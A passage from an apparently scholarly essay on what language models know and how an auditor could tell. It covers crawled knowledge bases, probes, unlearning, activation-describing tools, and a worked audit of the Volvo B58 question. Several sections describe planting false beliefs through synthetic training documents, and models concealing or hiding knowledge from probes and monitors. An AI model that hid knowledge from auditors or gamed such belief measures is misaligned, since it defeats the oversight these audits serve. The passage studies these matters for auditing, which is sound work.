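| Ancient Babylon | 1,670 | 0.33 | About 50% | 58% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 0.41 | About 58% | 61% |
| DAX 40 | 274 | 0.51 | About 68% | 69% |

Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the model's knowledge is consistent but expressed in different ways, but the last two columns are too close together to support this. If wording were the main difference, allowing for close matches would have raised the shares much more. In one pair of Babylon runs, only 152 of the 1,060 names unique to the first run had a close match in the second. The strict standard for a close match will have missed some looser paraphrases, but the runs still seem to differ more in what they mention than in how they word it.

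The lists differ so much partly because of how a crawl works. If the model omits a name, the crawl never reaches it and may also miss everything it would have led to. The Celestial Bull, a creature from Babylonian myth, had the same seven triples in two runs and none in the other eight, though GPT-4.1-mini presumably held the same information about it throughout. Well-known entities were more stable. On the topic of Babylon, J was 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most Wikidata statements and 0.22 for entities that were not in Wikidata.

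Starting from a different seed or raising the temperature to 1 made almost no difference, but changing the language made a large one. The Babylon crawl found 412 entities in Turkish, 859 in Arabic and 6,016 in Russian. Even after translation into English, only 28 per cent of the names on one language's list had a close match on another's.

*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) argues that a language model's degrees of belief attach to phrasings, not propositions. If that is right, a list in English would be a list of the model's attitudes to English sentences. The crawls fit this view but don't establish it, because a small difference in what the model mentions first can grow into a large difference between lists. Smolin and Wilder found consistency across differently worded questions, which counts against a strong version of the view, though they didn't test translation.

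### An encyclopedia written from memory

People mostly read models' answers as prose, so for *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles without looking anything up. The links in each article supplied subjects for the next ones. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote about 120,000 each.

Wikipedia covered 567 of 1,000 subjects sampled from GPT-5-mini's articles. Another model extracted up to ten claims from GPT-5-mini's article on each of those 567 subjects and compared them with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 68.4 per cent of the claims, contradicted 1.2 per cent and neither supported nor contradicted 30.5 per cent. The supported share fell from 94 per cent for subjects one link from the seed to 56 per cent for subjects six links away, while the contradicted share never rose above 2 per cent.

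Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMpedia* describes the unsettled claims as knowledge that the check could not reach. Their later paper on the project's website, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), also says that the evidence can't distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible invention. The second description is safer, given what happened to the "plausible" triples in the first GPTKB. If a model invents details about a village that hardly anyone has written about, sources will rarely contradict them.

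All three models started from Vannevar Bush, but only 7.3 per cent of the subjects they covered between them, or about 17 per cent of each model's articles, appeared in all three encyclopedias. Saeed and Razniewski take this as evidence that the models know different things. But they compared only the first 120,000 articles from each. By then DeepSeek had put about 396,000 subjects in its queue, so many of the subjects missing from its encyclopedia may have been queued but not yet written about.

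Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, measured omissions more directly. They asked 20 models for everything they knew about 500 subjects, then compared the answers with Wikipedia and up to 20 other web documents on each subject. The sources supported 67 per cent of GPT-5.4's statements, and those statements covered 26 per cent of the facts in the sources. GPT-5 Nano had more of its statements supported, at 83 per cent, but covered only 9 per cent of the facts. No model covered more than 35 per cent. The models may still have known many of the missing facts, since direct questions might have elicited them.

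### Epistemic twins

*Epistemic Twins* (2026), a position paper from the same group, proposes a research programme based on this work. An epistemic twin is a large, readable approximation of a model's factual knowledge or beliefs that people can search and count without running the model. The paper argues that researchers need to know what to look for when they use benchmarks or study a model's internal mechanisms, but would not need to when they use a twin.

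This is true of the subjects, but the kind of question is fixed in advance, because the crawl consists of millions of requests for facts, each about one named thing.

A twin is also less complete than some descriptions suggest. TU Dresden's *Best demo award for GPTKB at ISWC* calls GPTKB a "largely complete" record of a model's factual knowledge, but Hu and colleagues say that methods like theirs give only a lower bound, because a better prompt might bring out more. Saeed and Razniewski warn that a model may know facts that its twin leaves out, and that the twin may include articles about subjects that don't exist.

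### What does an entry record?

Hu and colleagues call GPTKB a knowledge base because that is the usual term, but they say "belief base" would be just as appropriate. Fierro and colleagues set out five definitions of knowledge, and Hu and colleagues think the one that applies to GPTKB requires only that a statement be in the model's "knowledge bank", since GPTKB contains falsehoods and contradictions. Giordano and Razniewski now prefer "stated knowledge", meaning whatever a model produces in answer to an open question. Of these terms, "stated knowledge" implies the least and fits the method best.

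The software allowed the model to produce only triples, so the entries' resemblance to sentences from Fodor's belief box is no evidence that they are the stored beliefs a representationalist would hope to find. The model may also have worked out or invented an entry on the spot. For example, it probably didn't store "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI" during training and recall it later.

This affects Hu and colleagues' estimate of how much models can store. They divide GPT-4o-mini's parameters, which outsiders put at about 8 billion, by the 101 million triples, and get 79 parameters per triple. But the model may not have stored the triples it invented. Counting only the 31 per cent rated true gives about 255 parameters per triple. Researchers would have to examine the model's weights to find out which triples it had stored, and those weights are not public.

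On the dispositional account, an entry records only that the model produced this triple once, in response to one form of prompt. In 100 runs on Vannevar Bush, GPT-4o-mini usually gave either about 21 triples or about 38 per run. The final versions of Giordano and Razniewski's small lists do better because they include only triples that appeared in at least three of ten runs. This applies the stated-share definition of knowledge with a threshold of 0.3. It still tests only one of the dispositions that make up a belief, and a triple can miss the threshold because the crawl seldom reached its subject.

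An interpretationist would ask what the model was trying to do. According to the prompt, a popular subject may have 100 facts or more, so a model that aims to satisfy the request has a reason to keep going after it runs out of things it believes. The 78 or so wrong spouses might be false beliefs or attempts to supply an answer of the right kind, and the list alone isn't enough to tell which. Researchers could test a sample of triples as Smolin and Wilder tested judgments about patients, by offering the model bets and decisions that depend on whether each triple is true. If the model's choices fitted a triple it had written, there would be good reason to count that triple as a belief. Researchers would have to choose which triples to test, because this would be feasible for a few thousand but not for 100 million.

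### What the lists leave out

Hu and colleagues say that GPTKB covers only encyclopedic knowledge and leaves out a model's knowledge of language and of how to do things. The list might record that Koraku-en has pines, but not whether the model could explain how to prune one.

It also leaves out most general knowledge, because the prompt tells the model to return nothing if the subject isn't a named entity, so "pine" should not have a page, though Vannevar Bush does. Ghosh and colleagues sorted 1,000 entities from version 1.5 by field and found 60 per cent in the humanities, 24 per cent in the arts, 0.2 per cent in science and almost none in mathematics. The named-entity rule is a likelier explanation for this than a serious gap in the model's knowledge, which is what Ghosh and colleagues infer. Films and people have names of their own, while most of what there is to know about algebra isn't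 about any named thing.

Other beliefs don't fit into three slots. "If a storm is coming, the garden closes early" is conditional, and "most castle towns grew up around a moat" isn't about any particular town. A triple also has no place for a degree of belief, so a guess looks the same as a certainty. Articles can express all of this, but the LLMpedia check leaves much of it out. It covers only claims that make a single statement about the article's subject, and it skips hypotheticals and instructions.

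These omissions matter most to someone who wants an inventory to find unforeseen dangers. Ghosh and colleagues searched version 1.5 for sensitive information and found only two phone numbers, one email address and no home addresses. They describe the model's knowledge as well filtered. But the crawl used only ordinary requests for facts, and they add that their search gives no formal guarantee of privacy and differs from research that attacks models to extract private data. A model that had learned a thousand home addresses, but had also learned not to reveal them in response to such requests, could have produced the same list.

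## Can an auditor establish that a model knows, or does not know, one given thing?

If an auditor asks a model for a person's home address and it answers correctly, she has good evidence that it knows the address. But if it names the wrong street, she can't conclude that it doesn't know.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

When a model says that Koraku-en is in Okayama, the main alternative to knowledge is a lucky guess. An auditor can test for this by asking where other gardens are. If the model places them all in Okayama, its answer about Koraku-en is weak evidence of knowledge. Correct answers for every garden would make a lucky guess unlikely.

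A wrong answer leaves more possibilities open. If the auditor samples 1,000 answers to one question and none is correct, she can be fairly confident that the model answers correctly less than 0.3 per cent of the time. A model with a rate of 0.3 per cent would give no correct answers in about one such sample in 20, since 0.997 to the power 1,000 is about 0.05. But a million users asking the same question could still receive up to 3,000 correct answers. Her result also covers only one wording. The model might answer correctly in Japanese or after reasoning for an hour, and someone with access to the weights might get the correct answer by training the model further.

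This asymmetry depends on what "knows" means. On the some-prompt definition, one success shows that the model knows, while "it doesn't know" is a claim about every admissible prompt. On the every-paraphrase definition, one failure shows that the model doesn't know. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of each kind. A model encodes a fact if it can supply the fact in at least one of two tasks that begin with the Wikipedia passage where it appears. The model knows the fact only if it can answer four questions about it, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at that club. Someone worried about dangerous information needs to rule out encoding as well, which is much harder.

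The evidence an auditor needs also depends on the account of belief.

| Account | Evidence that the model has the belief | Evidence that it lacks the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | It gives and uses the answer across a stated range of prompts and tasks | It fails across that range, with no excuse such as an instruction to keep quiet |
| Interpretationist | Crediting it with the belief predicts choices it has not yet made | Ignorance predicts its choices better than the belief combined with a motive for hiding it |
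| Representationalist | An internal state carries the information, and altering that state alters what the model does | A search that can find similar beliefs finds no such state |

The dispositional account makes it easiest to conclude that a model does not know something, because the auditor can sample prompts from the range she has stated. But that conclusion doesn't cover prompts outside the range. On the representationalist account, the conclusion is only as reliable as the auditor's search of the model for a representation of that knowledge.

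### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Experiments on hidden knowledge compare what a model says with what a probe can read from its activations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another model mark them, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They then scored every answer and calculated

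K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

Three of their scoring methods used only the model's output probabilities: how likely it was to write the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and how likely it was to output "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. They compared these with a probe that was trained on other questions and read the model's activations as it processed the question and answer together.

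On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best of the other methods. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. On about 7 per cent of questions, the model gave no correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

Ranking an answer first is easier than producing it, because the researchers have already put it among the candidates. The number of wrong candidates also matters, because random scores would rank a single correct answer first about one time in 200 against 200 wrong answers, but one time in six against five. The average gap is stronger evidence because it appeared in all 12 combinations of model and question type.

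Later work suggests that models can recall much of this information, but with difficulty. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of them, but couldn't recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models encoded but didn't directly know. The Wikipedia passages in the test might have helped models guess the missing facts, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning still helps when models get many attempts, so an auditor can't replace reasoning with more samples.

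Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, supplied only the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. The first token also makes guessing easier, since anyone who knows the names of Japanese cities might complete "Oka" as "Okayama". To control for this, they also gave the models wrong first tokens of the same type, to which the models had assigned equal probability. The models continued the correct first tokens more confidently, which suggests that they recognised the correct ones.

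### Planting a belief to test the audit

Testing an audit on a model whose beliefs we already know would help, but such models are hard to find. Smith and colleagues argue that this is a major obstacle to testing lie detectors, and that there may be no fact about what some current models believe. One way around the problem is to give a model a belief and then check whether the audit finds it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims and Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour, to absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, they had a model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama on these along with ordinary web pages. They compared this with putting the claim in the prompt and with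 editing the weights directly, both of which take less compute.

They ran three tests, which correspond roughly to the evidence in the table above. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they tested generality by asking the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested robustness by telling the model that its training had included something false and by having another model argue with it for four turns. Finally, they used probes to check whether the activations for the claim resembled those for true statements.

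Direct editing did poorly. Training on documents worked well on all three tests for most claims, but not for the most absurd ones. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On the dispositional account, this is an in-between case like Ellen's.

The prompted model is the most useful case for an auditor. It used the claim in other tasks, and a standard truth probe classified the claim as true, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. An auditor who relied on the probe would have missed this and concluded that the model believed the claim.

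Slocum and colleagues also trained probes specifically to separate planted falsehoods from true statements in a smaller Llama model. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Even when a probe finds a difference, the model may still believe the claim. The probe may have detected traces of the wording in the planted documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

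Sutradhar and Roger (November 2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept whatever claim appeared in a marked slot in its prompt. They counted how often it acted on a new false claim without mentioning the slot. On simple questions, it did so 9 per cent of the time before training and 86 per cent after training on 10,000 other claims. Under pressure, however, it still abandoned the claim more often than a model trained on documents about that claim. They also translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared often when the original model processed a false claim, but rarely when the trained model did.

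Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the slot. They warn that this makes their results harder to trust, because it trained the model to do well on the measure they used to detect belief. Any audit whose questions a developer used in training would have the same problem.

Planted beliefs can also make a negative verdict more informative. Suppose an auditor's tests find a share d of planted facts and never report one that isn't there. If she starts with a probability p that the model knows the fact, then after the tests find nothing, the probability is

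p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model knows a fact, and her tests then fail to find it. That chance falls to about 5 per cent if the same tests find 95 of 100 planted facts, but only to 29 per cent if they find 60. These figures hold only if the planted facts are as hard to find as the one she cares about. A fact that appeared in 40,000 documents is probably easier to find than one from a single obscure page, and a model that has learned to hide something may be harder to test than either figure implies.

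### When training removes an answer

Developers sometimes train a model further to remove a particular piece of information, which researchers call unlearning. If the model then stops giving the answer, the training may have erased the information or only stopped the model from expressing it. Gekhman and colleagues cite 2024 studies suggesting that a model can fail to recall a fact after further training but still encode information about it. Information that developers thought they had removed has also come back after a little more training.

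An auditor can test whether a model still holds facts that its developer tried to remove by training it on some of them and asking about the others. If it answers correctly, the weights probably still held those other facts, unless the model could infer them from the ones it was trained on. If she instead trains the model on the fact she is asking about, she can't tell from a correct answer whether the weights held that fact before.

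How thoroughly the auditor needs to test depends on who will have the model. Users of a hosted assistant can try different prompts but usually can't change its weights freely. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, so "it doesn't know" is a much stronger claim about an open model than about a hosted one.

### A running record of thoughts

Chalmers's idea of thought logging suggests a different audit, in which the auditor watches for the fact to appear while the model works on something else. Lewis's format for an entry includes a context as well as a degree of belief and a time, because the same sentence can express different propositions in different contexts. An entry might read, "The assistant believes, to degree 0.9, at token 212, the proposition that 'Korakuen has a pond' expresses in a guidebook to Okayama." In a guidebook to Tokyo, the same words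 would be about a different garden.

Chalmers suggests that the log record only occurrent attitudes. Such a log would be finite, because a text has a limited number of tokens and the network computes a limited number of activations for each. He would also like the log to record which earlier attitudes led to each new one, and which mechanisms were responsible.

No current method comes close to doing this in full. Causal tracing and probes need someone to supply the proposition, sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and it isn't clear that any of these methods could record goals. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences and may include its goals and probabilities. But Chalmers notes that this reasoning is often wrong about what produced the answer and probably leaves out a great deal.

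Even a perfect log would help an auditor more in establishing that a model knows something than that it doesn't. If "the key step is q" appeared in the log while a model was refusing to discuss nerve agents, that would be strong evidence that it knew the step. But the model might also know the step without it appearing in the log, because it might not have come up.

### Tools that describe activations in words

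Some recent tools produce something like entries for a thought log. One such tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested theirs on models they had trained on biographies of 100 invented people. They gave each model only a person's name, then asked the oracle questions such as what that person's favourite food was. The oracle was right about 14 per cent of the time with open models and 35 per cent with Claude Haiku 3.5.

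The open models could answer such questions themselves more than 80 per cent of the time, so an auditor who treated the oracle's failures as evidence that the models did not know the answers would usually have been wrong. The models' knowledge was also uneven, since they did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

An oracle can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that text. The invented biographies guard against this, because the answer appears nowhere in the prompt.

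A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in words without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

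A good reconstruction doesn't show that every statement in the description is true, so they also tested the tool on cases with known answers and compared its output with that of other methods. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the change into activations and added these to the model's own. The new rhyme followed the edit about half the time.

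The descriptions still contain many false details. One described a text as mentioning a particular Korean historical record, when the text was only about Korean history in general. Claims about broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several nearby tokens. But an audit usually depends on a detail. If an auditor needs to find out which city a model places a Japanese garden in, a description that only identifies the theme as Japanese gardens doesn't help much.

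*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this weakness. The true description of an activation won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. Against fluent descriptions containing one, two or four false claims, it won only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An example of such a description would be one that puts Koraku-en in Tokyo instead of Okayama.

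These tools can still reveal things that prompting misses. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language, in 32 wordings. With almost every wording, it did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. This looks like hidden knowledge, although the model that wrote the descriptions had extra training and may have worked out some of the answers itself.

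Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which such tools didn't help predict whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. If that is true more generally, an auditor can learn little about a model's dispositions in other conversations from a description of its activations in one.

### An audit of the Volvo B58

The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" Their results cover the first four steps of an audit.

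1. State the fact and which answers count. "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" are both correct. The other candidates are "BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis".
2. Ask the question. The model gives "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. "Volvo Buses" didn't appear in any of the 1,000 samples. An auditor who asked once would almost certainly record that the model didn't know.
3. Ask the model whether each answer is correct. It gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same high probability of being true.
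4. Apply the probe. It ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
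| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gekhman and colleagues take this as an example of a model that encodes a fact but fails to express it. An auditor should be more cautious, because a random ordering would put both correct answers on top one time in 15, and the probe scores even "Volvo Buses" below 0.5. The probe may also have responded to a repeated word, since both correct answers contain a word from the question and none of the wrong answers do.

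The audit therefore needs two more steps.

5. Rule out the repeated word. The auditor could ask who made the B58 bus without mentioning Volvo, and apply the probe to products whose names include a company that didn't make them.
6. Find out whether the model uses the information. She could ask it to order spare parts for a B58 bus and see which company it contacts, then shift its activations along the probe's direction and see whether its choice changes.

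Without those steps, the three accounts support different provisional verdicts. On the dispositional account, the model is between believing and not believing that Volvo Buses makes the B58, but closer to not believing it, because it accepts that answer when someone offers it but otherwise nearly always gives a different one. That is enough reason for a bus company not to rely on the model. If the auditor only wanted to know whether the model could ever reveal the manufacturer, the answer would be yes, because it should output "Volvo" about 12 times in 1,000.

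An interpretationist would leave the question open. The model may have taken "B58" to mean the engine, in which case "BMW" expresses a true belief about the engine and is no evidence of what the model believes about the bus. Its choice of supplier for the spare parts would be better evidence, because a belief about the engine wouldn't explain where it looked for, say, a bus door.

On the representationalist account, the probe is some evidence of a stored belief, but not enough for a verdict of yes. Even if the activations carry the right information, that information evidently didn't determine the model's usual answer. The verdict would change to yes if shifting those activations changed where the model ordered the door.
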